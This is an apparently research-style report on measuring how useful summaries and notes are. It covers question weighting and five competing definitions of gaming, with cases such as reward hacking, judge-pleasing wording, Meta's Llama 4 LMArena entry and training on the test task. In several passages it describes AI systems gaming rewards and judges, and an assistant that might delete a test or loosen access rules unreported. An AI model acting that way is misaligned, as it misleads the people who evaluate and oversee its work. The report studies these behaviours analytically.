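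Logs can miss rare questions. If a question makes up one in a thousand of those asked, there is a 37% chance that a log of 1,000 questions doesn't contain it. It is also hard to tell from a log how much a wrong or missing answer would matter, and logs contain only what people typed. People may stop asking about things that the system has never been able to answer, so an old gap in the text can make a question look unimportant.

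Search software can also influence which queries appear in a log. According to *Query Auto-Completion for Rare Prefixes* (2015), search engines that complete a user's query typically suggest queries from past logs. Some queries in a new log are therefore there partly because earlier users typed them.

If the designer knows that a log over-represents one group, reweighting can help. Suppose nurses wrote 90% of the logged questions and patients' families wrote 10%, but both groups should count equally. The designer multiplies the weight of each nurse's question by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the weight of each family's question by 0.5/0.1, or 5. But reweighting can't add questions that are missing from the log, and if the log has only a few family questions, the evidence about families still comes from only those few.

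#### Interviews with readers

Interviews are a better source for *c* because an interviewer can ask what a reader did with an answer and what would have happened if it had been wrong. They can also uncover needs that readers never typed in. But people are likely to remember one frightening night better than two hundred routine questions about appointments, and some will describe the questions they think a conscientious nurse should ask rather than the ones they asked. A clinic could reasonably take frequencies from a log and estimate *c* from interviews.

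#### Expert lists

Experts can identify a critical question before a missing answer harms anyone. The "vital" and "okay" labels on nuggets are a rough version of a list of such questions. But experts can misjudge how often a question is asked, or give too much space to their own specialty.

Whoever lists the topics must also decide how much each one counts. Tavakoli and colleagues use two questions for each of ten memory abilities in every conversation, so an average over all the questions gives each ability a weight of 10%, however often users rely on it. They also had a model add material to the plans for the synthetic conversations so that there would be enough to test three of the abilities: resolving contradictions, updating information and following instructions.

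That is a sensible way to find out which abilities a system lacks, but the average is harder to interpret. Suppose one memory scores 0.8 on simple recall and 0.4 on contradictions, while another scores 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, the second memory has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.60. If nine out of ten real questions are simple recall, the first does, 0.76 to 0.61. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on validity, mentions the test blueprint as one kind of evidence for generalization. A blueprint is a plan for how many questions each topic gets, so it lets people see the weights and object to them.

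#### Questions generated from user profiles

A model can also invent the users. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test GraphRAG, Microsoft's system for answering questions about large collections of documents. GraphRAG extracts people, places, organizations and the relationships between them, sorts these into groups, and summarizes each group before any question arrives. The usual alternative is to search for the passages most similar to the question and answer from those.

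To get test questions, Edge and colleagues gave a model a short description of each collection and asked for five likely users, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, or 125 questions in total. For a set of technology podcasts, one invented user was a journalist trying to understand how technology leaders see regulation, and one of the journalist's questions was how guests perceive the impact of privacy laws. To keep the evaluation fair, the researchers did not generate the questions from the documents themselves.

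The instructions also said that each question must require understanding the whole collection, without looking up specific facts. This choice strongly affects what the results mean. When a model judged pairs of answers, approaches that drew on the whole collection beat ordinary search on comprehensiveness in 72% to 83% of comparisons for the podcasts and 72% to 80% for a set of news articles. Ordinary search won on directness, meaning how specifically and clearly an answer addressed the question.

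As a check, Edge and colleagues counted the factual claims in the answers. GraphRAG's answers averaged about 32 to 34 claims, compared with 25 to 27 for ordinary search. This supports the verdict that GraphRAG's answers were more comprehensive, but the extra claims don't help a user who only wants to know one date.

Edge and colleagues limit their conclusion to questions about a whole collection, and it seems well supported within those limits. It doesn't show which system a designer should install for users who mostly look things up. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) tested both approaches on four established summarization datasets, where most questions concern specific roles or events. It also found that a model judge's verdict can depend on the order of the two answers.

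Microsoft later widened the range of questions with *BenchmarkQED*, a set of programs for testing such systems. One of the programs generates four types of question, each either local or global and either data-driven or activity-driven. Local questions target specific details, and global questions target general aspects such as themes. For data-driven questions, the model starts from sampled text, and for activity-driven questions, it starts from things that people might do with the data. The examples below are invented, for a collection of clinic records.

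| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | What dose did the ward prescribe on March 3? | What reasons for readmission come up most often? |
| Activity-driven | Can the patient I am visiting today take penicillin? | Which discharge practices should the clinic change? |

Data-driven questions tend to be about what the text states plainly, and are unlikely to cover something it should have mentioned but didn't. Activity-driven questions can cover such omissions, but they depend on a model's description of what nurses or journalists do each day. The four types of question also come without weights, so a designer who generates the same number of each is treating them as equally important.

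People can check whether generated questions are realistic. *PerQA* (2026), a benchmark about personal data such as calendars, purchases and workouts, builds its data from synthetic personas and has a model generate the questions. In a user study, local students confirmed that the questions were realistic. This is useful evidence that the questions aren't absurd, but someone can recognize a question about an allergy as realistic without knowing whether such questions make up 5% or 50% of all questions.

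The same goes for attempts to vary the invented users. *Demographically-inspired query variants using an LLM* (2025) uses a model to rewrite the queries in existing test collections so that they reflect more of the diversity of search engine users. This can show whether a system handles different people's queries, but the designer still needs a log or a survey to find out how many such people the system will actually serve.

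### Disagreements that data can't settle

#### Average or worst case

The clinic could try to limit the worst possible loss rather than the average loss. If omitting the allergy can lead to a loss of 20, including it reduces the worst possible loss to 1. A clinic following this worst-case rule would therefore always include the allergy. But it could choose either diet (a total value of 1.15) or dose (1.50) as the second fact, because the worst possible loss is 1 in both cases.

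A practical compromise is to list the facts that must never be missing and fill the remaining space with the facts that have the highest average value. But such lists tend to grow, because every department can name a fact it considers essential, and a note with room for two facts can't hold three. Weights are harder to agree on, but setting them forces people to say what they would give up.

Averages can also hide a badly served group. Suppose families ask 20% of the clinic's questions, and 50% of their questions are about the appointment, 35% about diet, 10% about dose and 5% about the allergy. The dose-and-appointment note still answers 80% of all questions, but it answers 85% of nurses' questions and only 60% of families'. Freiesleben and Zezulka include fairness across subgroups among the conditions for basing a decision on a score, and Crooks and colleagues want strong justification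 for an assessment that seriously harms even a minority.

#### Today's questions or tomorrow's

Kane notes that the uses of a score can change as new needs arise, and the evidence for it then has to change too. A text's readers can also change. Degtiar and Rose (2023), writing about medical and social studies, distinguish between extending a result to a larger population that includes the people studied and applying it to a population at least partly outside the one studied. A log of nurses' questions about a note is an example of the second, harder case if the note will later go home with the patient.

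Suppose the note gets 100 questions on the ward, in the original proportions, and then 300 at home, of which 20% concern the dose, 40% the appointment, 35% the diet and 5% the allergy. Suppose also that all mistakes count equally. A note covering the appointment and diet would answer 270 of the 400 questions, while one covering the dose and appointment would answer 260. The best permanent note therefore covers the appointment and diet, even though it answers only 45% of the questions on the ward.

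If someone can write a new note when the patient goes home, the two notes together answer 305 questions (80 + 225). A designer should ask how long a text will last and whether anyone will still have the source when the questions change. A note that is easy to replace can focus on today's questions. If the software deletes the source, as it does with the conversation about the login fault, the writer has more reason to keep facts that nobody needs yet.

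#### Whose questions

The patient suffers most of the harm from an allergy mistake but may never read the note. Weighting by *c* takes the patient into account, provided that *c* includes harm to people other than the reader. A programmer who reads the note about the login fault may want to know only whether users can log in again, while the company's security team may want to know whether the assistant loosened any access rules to fix the fault.

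One argument for serving only the reader is that writing for other audiences leaves less space for what the reader needs. Another is that other audiences, such as a security team, can go to the full record if someone has kept it. The argument for including them is strongest when they can't get the information elsewhere, or when the reader has no reason to ask for it. For example, a programmer who is pleased that the tests pass is unlikely to ask whether the assistant deleted one of them.

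A designer can't learn from logs how much weight to give the security team's questions relative to the programmer's. Ho and Polikoff open their account of school accountability by asking who holds whom accountable, with which scores and for what purpose. A designer could ask the same about an artifact. The security team and the programmer may need separate texts, or a single text with a fixed share for each.

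### When nobody can name the distribution

When a designer can't say who will read a text or why, giving every question the same weight is still a choice about how much each one matters, and its effect depends on how someone divided up the questions. If the clinic's tester splits "dose" into "how much" and "how often", equal weighting makes the dose count twice as much.

One alternative is to compare a few plausible distributions of questions and look for a text that does tolerably well under all of them. Suppose the clinic doesn't know how many questions will come from the ward and how many from home. The best note for the ward answers 80% of the questions there, and the best note for home answers 75% of the questions there. A note's regret in each setting is how far it falls short of the best note for that setting.

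| Facts in the note | Ward | Home | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, appointment | 80% | 60% | 15 points |
| Dose, diet | 65% | 55% | 20 points |
| Appointment, diet | 45% | 75% | 35 points |

The dose-and-appointment note has the smallest maximum regret, and all three possible notes that mention the allergy do worse. The clinic didn't need probabilities for the two settings, but someone still had to think of the settings.

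*Universal adaptability* addresses a related problem in statistics. It proposes a way to draw conclusions from one population that should also hold for later populations whose make-up differs in unknown ways, without a separate estimate for each. A similar method might help a designer who has questions from many kinds of reader but doesn't know what the eventual mix will be, though it can't supply questions that no reader in the data has had.

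The remaining option is to claim less. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure from educational testing in which researchers state the conclusion they want, list what would have to be true for it to hold, look for evidence for and against, and then narrow the conclusion to fit what they find. A tester who can't name an intended distribution can still report that readers answered 90% of a published list of questions about doses and appointments, but not that the note is 90% as useful as the patient's full record.

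## Five definitions of gaming, tested on the same cases

A tester who claims only what the evidence supports can still be misled by a text tailored to the test. So far, this report has roughly defined gaming as tailoring that raises the score without providing the usefulness the score is supposed to show. By that definition, the login note that repeated its four answers is gaming. But the definition doesn't specify what counts as usefulness or what to compare the text with. People who train AI systems, design incentives and validate exams have dealt with these questions differently, and their work yields five definitions that sometimes conflict.

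### The definitions

The most familiar definition, the intention definition, depends on what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines gaming in almost the same way, as satisfying the letter of the task without solving it as desired.

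The true-value definition replaces the intention with a number. The true reward stands for everything the designer wants, and the proxy reward is what training actually measures. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing what to do), π and π′, such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

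*J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average totals a policy earns under each reward. The clinic's four probes are hackable in this sense if all mistakes are equally serious. The note with the dose and diet did better on the probes than the note with the dose and appointment, but answered fewer real questions.

Very few proxies pass this test. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but its proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. Skalse and colleagues show that this pair of rewards is unhackable if the robot can only pick a set of rooms to clean. The pair becomes hackable if the robot may also choose by lottery. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. A 90% chance of cleaning the attic and kitchen, with a 10% chance of cleaning nothing, averages 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a robot may use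 any such lottery, a pair is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. Nearly every question-based score is therefore hackable, which is a useful warning about scores but doesn't separate a good text from a bad one.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, judge the result of training instead, by comparing it with a base policy, such as ordinary human behavior. Their definition has two parts. The proxy must correlate with the true reward (*r* > 0) in the situations that the base policy produces, and the policy optimized for the proxy must then earn less true reward than the base policy:

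*J*(π, *R*) < *J*(π_base, *R*)

In the traffic example, the true aim is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Automated cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. For a text, the natural base is a plain version that the writer would have produced without regard to the test.

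Statistics supplies the fresh-questions definition. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish a model's average error on the items in a test from its expected error on new items from the same distribution. Applied to texts, gaming is the part of a gain that doesn't carry over to fresh questions from the intended distribution. If *s* is the score on the probes and *v* the score on fresh questions, that part is

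[*s*(tailored) − *s*(plain)] − [*v*(tailored) − *v*(plain)]

This is the tailored text's held-out gap minus the plain text's, so probes that happen to be easy for both texts don't count against the writer.

The cause definition comes from research on strategic classification, the study of how people change their behavior when a rule will judge them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, contrast effort that improves an underlying attribute, such as a student's knowledge, with effort that improves only the features an evaluator can see. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the contrast exact. If *f* is the rule and *Y* is the property that the evaluator cares about, they define the improvement that *f* brings about as

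*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after people respond to *f*] − E[*Y*]

The rule encourages improvement if *I*(*f*) is above zero and gaming otherwise. Suppose an employer favors programmers who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. They are improving if contributing makes them better programmers, but gaming if skill leads people to contribute and contributing teaches them nothing. Miller and colleagues also define the quantity for a single individual, and that version can be applied to a single text.

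Finally, the conclusion definition builds on Kane's view of validity, which Reynolds (2026) applies to AI benchmarks in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the reasoning as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement *M* and assumptions *A* together imply an inference *I*. On this view, tailoring is gaming if it makes one of the assumptions false and thereby makes the conclusion people draw from the score false.

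### Six texts

In each of the six invented cases below, the baseline is a plain text that would let readers answer 60% of the probes and 60% of fresh questions.

- **Support page.** A software company takes the questions that customers asked most often last year and answers them on a single page. Readers can answer 90% of the probes and 88% of fresh questions.
- **Leaked priorities.** The writer of a hospital note sees all ten probes in advance. They happen to be the ten most important questions, with 95% of the total weight. The note answers those ten and nothing else, so readers can answer 100% of the probes and 95% of fresh questions by weight.
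- **Unaided guess.** A writer who hasn't seen the probes expects names, dates and figures, because they are easy to mark, and fills a memory with them. The guess is right about the probes, and the score rises to 85%. But readers mostly want to know why people made certain decisions, and can answer only 63% of fresh questions.
- **Bare answers.** A client orders a report with evidence for its claims. The writer cuts the evidence to make room for more answers. Readers can now answer 85% of both the probes and fresh questions, but the client can't check any of the answers and would rather have had the plain report.
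- **Briefing.** A minister asks only what a proposed dam will cost, and an aide's briefing answers every question about that. An archivist later files it, with its perfect score, as a summary of the whole public inquiry into the dam. People with general questions about the inquiry can answer 20% of them.
- **Wording for the judge.** A judge model looks for answers directly in a report. The writer adds no information but phrases vague claims in a confident style that the judge tends to credit. The score rises to 70% on the probes and on fresh questions, while human readers can still answer only 60%.

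The table shows which cases count as gaming under each definition. It uses Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the true-value definition. For the conclusion definition, it assumes people conclude from the score that readers can rely on the text for roughly that share of questions.

| Text | Intention | True value | Fresh questions | Cause | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support page | No | No | No | No | No |
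| Leaked priorities | No | No | No | No | No, unless the conclusion is about the writer |
| Unaided guess | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bare answers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Briefing | No | After relabeling | After relabeling | No | After relabeling |
| Wording for the judge | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The support page looks the most like an answer key, but it isn't gaming by any of the five definitions. Its questions came from the people it serves, so a text isn't suspicious just because it lists expected questions and answers.

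### What fresh questions can't detect

The fresh-questions definition misses the wording case because the wording inflates the judge's scores for answers to new questions as much as for answers to the old ones, so the whole ten-point gain remains. To detect the problem, the tester would have to change the judge as well as the questions, or ask people to answer from the report.

Fresh questions fail to catch bare answers for a different reason. The answers are right, so they pass, but the client also wanted to be able to check them. The tester could add questions such as "What is the evidence for this figure?", but only after noticing that evidence matters.

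*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on fresh questions alone. Wang and Heckel compared a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had further trained to reason better. The trained versions scored about 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then gave all the models brief practice at the benchmark's kind of task, first using one solved example and then using the models' own majority answers as the reward. Most of the difference disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from familiarity with the task. Models trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage.

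In another test, Wang and Heckel let models practice on half of a benchmark's questions, and accuracy was almost the same on the other half. So familiarity with a type of question helps with unseen questions of that type, and a held-out set from the same benchmark won't reveal this advantage. Score inflation in schools is similar, in that drilling for an exam raises students' scores more than their knowledge.

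A defender of the definition can reply that it calls for fresh questions from the intended distribution, not another batch from the benchmark. If users will ask questions in the benchmark's format, familiarity with that format is useful to them. This reply is right, but it makes the test much harder to run.

More probes wouldn't stop judge-pleasing wording either, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's model explains why. In it, someone divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the features those actions affect. In their example, a teacher sees test and homework scores but not whether a student studied, cheated on the test or looked up the homework answers.

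Suppose an hour of study adds one point to both the test and homework scores, an hour of cheating adds 1.5 points to the test, and an hour of looking up answers adds 1.5 to the homework. If the teacher grades only the test, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If both scores count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points and either shortcut adds 1.5, so the student studies. But if each shortcut adds 3 points an hour, the student can replace an hour of study with half an hour of each shortcut and gain 1.5 points on each score instead of 1, so no weighting makes study the best choice.

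A phrase that appeals to the judge is a very effective shortcut because it takes few words and can earn extra credit on every probe. Changing the probes' weights won't remove the incentive to use it. The evaluator needs to measure something the phrase can't improve, such as how well people perform when they use the text.

### Gains that are mostly empty

The unaided guess raised the score by 25 points, but by only 3 points on fresh questions. By the fresh-questions definition, the other 22 points are gaming. By the true-value definition, there is no gaming, because readers are slightly better off than with the plain text. The case also counts as improvement by the cause definition, because *I* is above zero.

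Both verdicts are defensible for deciding whether to use the text, since a reader choosing between 63% and 60% should take 63%. The verdicts are much less helpful for deciding whether to report the 85% or train the writer on it. *I* has no minimum size, so a tiny improvement can excuse a huge inflation of the score.

This matters because, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, when a language model fails, its output rarely collapses completely. More often, the model learns to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective. A definition that requires usefulness to fall below a baseline will miss many such cases.

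Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether a note counts as hacking can also depend on the choice of baseline. The clinic's note with the dose and diet maximizes the score and answers 65% of real questions. If the usual writer picks two of the four facts at random, the score and the true value correlate across the notes (*r* ≈ 0.44), and the notes answer 50% on average. The dose-and-diet note beats that average, so it doesn't count as hacking. If the usual writer instead chooses the dose and appointment 70% of the time and each of the other five pairs 6% of the time, the correlation is still positive (*r* ≈ 0.28), but the average rises to 69%, so the same note counts as hacking.

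Laidlaw and colleagues would probably accept this. They chose the threshold because a designer may be better off with the base policy if the optimized system does worse. The sensible base for a text is then whatever people would use if nobody had tailored it.

They tested the definition in five simulated settings, including traffic control and training a language model on human preferences. The proxies correlated with the true reward at first, but optimizing them pushed the true reward below the base policy's in every setting. In the language-model setting, where a larger and more robust reward model stood in for the true reward, it fell from 16.37 to 9.16. Most of the settings were already known examples of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition catches typical cases, but not how often it misses milder ones.

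The main objection to the cause definition is that it requires a designer to know what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the property. Even a rule based on a symptom can encourage improvement, if the easiest way to change the symptom involves changing the cause. An employer can rarely run the experiment that would reveal this structure.

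Texts are easier to experiment on than job applicants. A tester can remove one passage, give the two versions to similar readers, and see whether their answers differ. Shen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with edited instruction files. The tester still has to decide which property to measure, and Kleinberg and Raghavan let the evaluator decide which kinds of effort are valuable. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" often expresses a moral judgment, usually from the viewpoint of whoever runs the system.

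Later work relaxes some of these models' assumptions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who don't fully know the rule or what causes what, much like a writer who has to guess the probes. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that in its model, people close to a pass mark choose manipulation, which is easy but may fail, over improvement, which is harder but sure to work. If writers respond similarly, a tester who sets a pass mark should look most carefully at texts that barely pass.

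### Leaked questions that matter

By the fresh-questions definition, almost all of the tailoring in the example's hospital note is sound, even though most people would call it cheating to write the note from leaked probes. The score rose by 40 points, and 35 of those points carried over to fresh questions. Readers of the note can answer questions that carry 95% of the total weight, up from 60%.

This depends on what "fresh" means. If the tester draws new questions from the intended distribution, most of them will repeat the ten that leaked, because those are what nurses need to know. Many testers would instead exclude any question the writer had seen. The remaining questions have only 5% of the weight, and the leaked note answers none of them, while the plain note answers 60%. Excluding known questions is a good test of whether the writer can cope without a leak, but here it greatly understates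 the leaked note's value to the ward.

The conclusion definition separates two claims. This note will serve the ward well, but that doesn't show that its writer knows what nurses need, because someone gave the writer the list. If the hospital uses the score to choose a writer for the next thousand patients, the leak makes the score an unreliable guide, and the next note may be no better than a plain one.

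The leak could also count as gaming under the cause definition, if the property of interest were the writer's judgment rather than the note's usefulness. The disagreement between the cause and conclusion definitions resembles an older one about validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a correspondence account, on which validity is a feature of the measuring instrument or its results (for example, because the property causes the score), and an argument-based account, on which it is a feature of the interpretation. They regard the two as complementary. A tester has to say which conclusion they want to draw from the score before they can know which property the leak should have improved.

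### A change of label

The minister's briefing was sound when the aide wrote it, because the minister wanted to know the cost and the briefing answered every question about it. The archivist then filed the same text as a general summary, for readers with different questions. It answers 20% of their questions, while a plain summary would answer 60%. The briefing now counts as gaming under the true-value and fresh-questions definitions, because both depend on how well it meets the new readers' needs.

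Under the intention and cause definitions, the aide still isn't gaming, because the aide did what the minister wanted and improved the property the minister cared about. That seems right as a judgment of the aide, but the archive's readers get no warning. Under the conclusion definition, the problem is in the label.

Reynolds uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to help explain how the label can mislead. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Likewise, a perfect score on ten questions about cost fits both "this text answers questions about the inquiry" and "this text answers questions about the inquiry's cost". Another hundred cost questions wouldn't distinguish the two claims. Reynolds recommends checking whether the evidence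 and the claim concern the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period. The briefing fails on population, because the test sampled one group's questions and the label is a claim about answering another's.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. In its announcement, reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison, Meta reported that one of them, Maverick, scored 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people choose between pairs of answers. The score came from "an experimental chat version", which was different from the model developers could download.

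The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that in LMArena's published comparisons, the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. These answers were worded to suit the judge, which here was the public. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena didn't forbid customized versions, and the entry had "Experimental" in its name, but nothing indicated that the results didn't apply to the freely available model. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a model customized for human preference, and it added the public version to the ranking.

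The episode was partly a labeling problem. People who like long, cheerful answers may have preferred the experimental version. Its score was some evidence about that version, but didn't support the conclusion that the downloadable model would rank as highly. heise also noted that it was unclear how much difference the customization made.

A serious objection to the conclusion definition is that it makes gaming depend on what other people say about a text. An honest writer could later count as gaming because an archivist was careless. The definition also seems too broad, since people can draw false conclusions from a score even when nobody tailored anything to it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how the same website let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. In a simulation, trying ten versions raised the highest score by about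 100 points. Submitting several versions can give an advantage even if they are identical, because one of them is likely to score higher by chance.

On the first part, the definition judges a use of the score, which needn't mean judging the writer. To meet the second part, the definition has to require that tailoring made the conclusion false. Publishing the luckiest of ten identical entries is misleading, but it isn't gaming in this sense. With that restriction, the conclusion definition handles the six cases best. A tester still needs fresh questions, different judges and experiments on the text to find out whether a conclusion is false.

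### Whether intent matters

The objection to the intention definition is that designers often don't know exactly what they intended until they see the result. People admired the originality of a move that astonished experts and helped AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat a champion, but they called it a loophole when the robot arm flipped the Lego block. Krakovna and colleagues concede that such solutions lie on a spectrum and that they have no objective way to tell original solutions from loopholes. They add that a developer of learning algorithms may even regard a loophole as a good sign, because the agent found a new way to achieve its stated objective.

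For texts, the designer can reduce this problem by writing down the intended questions and their weights before seeing any results. A tester can then measure the intention, which makes this definition hard to distinguish from the true-value one. The definition is still useful for faults that nobody thought to measure. For example, a client who gets a report full of bare answers and thinks "this isn't what I ordered" may be the first to realize that the score should have counted evidence.

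The intention discussed so far is the designer's. None of the five definitions mentions the writer's intention, although the word "gaming" suggests a schemer. If a phrase that pleases the judge appears in several of a writer's higher-scoring attempts, reinforcement learning can make it a habit without anyone planning it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the general point that imperfect rewards and enough optimization can produce reward hacking in otherwise well-behaved models. If a definition required the writer to intend the deception, most of what training produces would not count as gaming.

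Legal scholars face the same difficulty. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, observe that liability depends on intent in many areas of law. AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so such rules might leave harm from AI without a remedy. They recommend objective standards instead. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep intent in the law and propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose.

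The objective approach is better for deciding whether a score is misleading. A programmer who relies on the second login note is equally misinformed whether its writer acted deliberately or learned the habit in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) takes this approach in its instructions for a judge model, which must rate from 0 to 10 how strongly a response exhibits reward hacking, based on what the response does rather than what it claims to do.

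Intent matters more for predicting what the writer will do next. A person who knowingly wrote from leaked probes may do it again, and a manager can tell them to stop. If training produced the habit, the designer has to change the reward or the training data.

How developers describe the behavior during training can also affect what a model learns from it. Models that learn to hack rewards sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained some models with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable. These models showed less unrelated misbehavior than other reward hackers, and their scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. Training models beforehand on documents that described hacking as compatible with good behavior instilled that belief but did not protect them in the same way.

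## How much the writer may know about the scoring questions

The writer of the leaked hospital note saw the exact probes. Most writers know only something more general, such as who will read the text or how a program will mark it. The table below lists what a writer could know about how the login note is scored, from most general to most specific.

| What the writer knows | Example | What the writer can do with it |
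|---|---|---|
| The readers' needs | A programmer will take over the repair tomorrow | Put unfinished work first |
| The kinds of question | Questions will be about causes, repairs and remaining work | Leave out how the assistant searched the code |
| The scoring format | Every question has a one-word or one-number answer | Prefer names and codes to explanations |
| The judge's prompt | The judge gives credit only for facts stated outright | Spell out facts that a programmer would infer |
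| The exact questions | "Which endpoint returned the error?" | Answer that and skip the other endpoints |
| The answers | "/api/auth/login" | Write it down without reading the conversation |

An invented example shows where usefulness can stop growing. Suppose a source contains 100 facts, readers are equally likely to need any of 40 of them, and a note has room for 20. The scorer asks about 10 of those 40 facts, chosen at random. A writer who knows nothing about the readers and picks facts at random will answer, on average, 20% of the scorer's questions and 20% of the readers' questions. A writer who knows the kinds of question can pick all 20 facts from those 40, which raises both averages to 50%.

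A third writer also knows the 10 probes. This writer includes those 10 facts and 10 of the other 30, so the score rises to 100%, but the text still answers only 50% of readers' questions. If the writer repeats the 10 probe answers instead of including the 10 other facts, the text answers only 25% of readers' questions.

This result depends on the scorer picking the probes at random. If the 10 probes are instead the most important questions and carry 60% of the total weight, the third writer's first note answers about 73% of readers' questions by weight (60% plus a third of the remaining 40%). The writer then learns something new from the probes about what readers need.

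So knowing the exact questions can help a writer serve readers, if the questions contain information about readers that the writer didn't already have. The scoring format and the judge's prompt mostly contain information about the test, but knowing them can still help when the judge checks for something that readers also want.

### Preparing for a kind of task

People who compare language models have had to decide what counts as fair preparation for a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for practices that use knowledge of the test's tasks during training. For example, a developer who knows that a benchmark is multiple-choice might include many multiple-choice questions in the training data. They distinguish this from training on the test data, where the model sees the actual test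 items, and call only the second wrongful.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object to training on the test task because some models get more of it than others, which distorts comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, newer models seemed to be more accurate than older ones for the same amount of computation. The researchers' remedy is to give every model the same extra training on relevant task data before testing it. When they did this, the newer and older models followed the same trend. High accuracy, which had seemed to appear only in large models, began to appear in much smaller ones.

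Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extend the remedy to the problem that benchmarks for similar skills often rank the same models differently. They recommend equal preparation as a default part of testing. Their method needs a set of training examples for each benchmark. Wang and Heckel's brief practice needs only one solved example, and it also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together. We would expect this if unequal preparation had caused some of the disagreement.

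Some developers prepare for benchmarks openly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples and trains models on the documents that rank highest. Even the best matches were only moderately similar to the examples, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, so the models mostly learned from related material rather than copies of the questions.

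Developers can also search their training data for copies of test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a search can reveal that a model was trained on particular test items, but even if it finds no copies, the training set could still consist entirely of practice in the benchmark's format.

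To adapt the remedy for comparing two memory writers, a designer could tell both what kinds of question to expect and let both practice on the same examples. Any remaining difference in their scores is then less likely to come from one having more information about the test. Yu and colleagues came close to this when they gave their plain summarizer nearly the same list of details as their question-guessing method. Equal preparation makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of usefulness. For example, both writers will learn to supply dates if the practice questions ask for them, even if readers want reasons.

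### Knowing how the judge works

A writer who knows the judge's prompt can run the judge before submitting. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, studied the equivalent for search engines. Their judge was UMBRELA, which uses a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Other researchers had used it on 75 systems from a 2024 TREC evaluation and concluded that it could replace human assessors.

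The case for replacement rested on Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Tau between UMBRELA's ranking of systems and the human assessors' ranking was 0.89, or 0.84 among the top 60 systems.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used the judge, by re-sorting each system's list of passages by UMBRELA's grades. According to the human assessors, this consistently improved the results, but it also made the judge much less informative. Tau among the top 60 systems fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and 12 systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while the human assessments put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40, meaning the judge put seven of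 the ten pairs in the wrong order.

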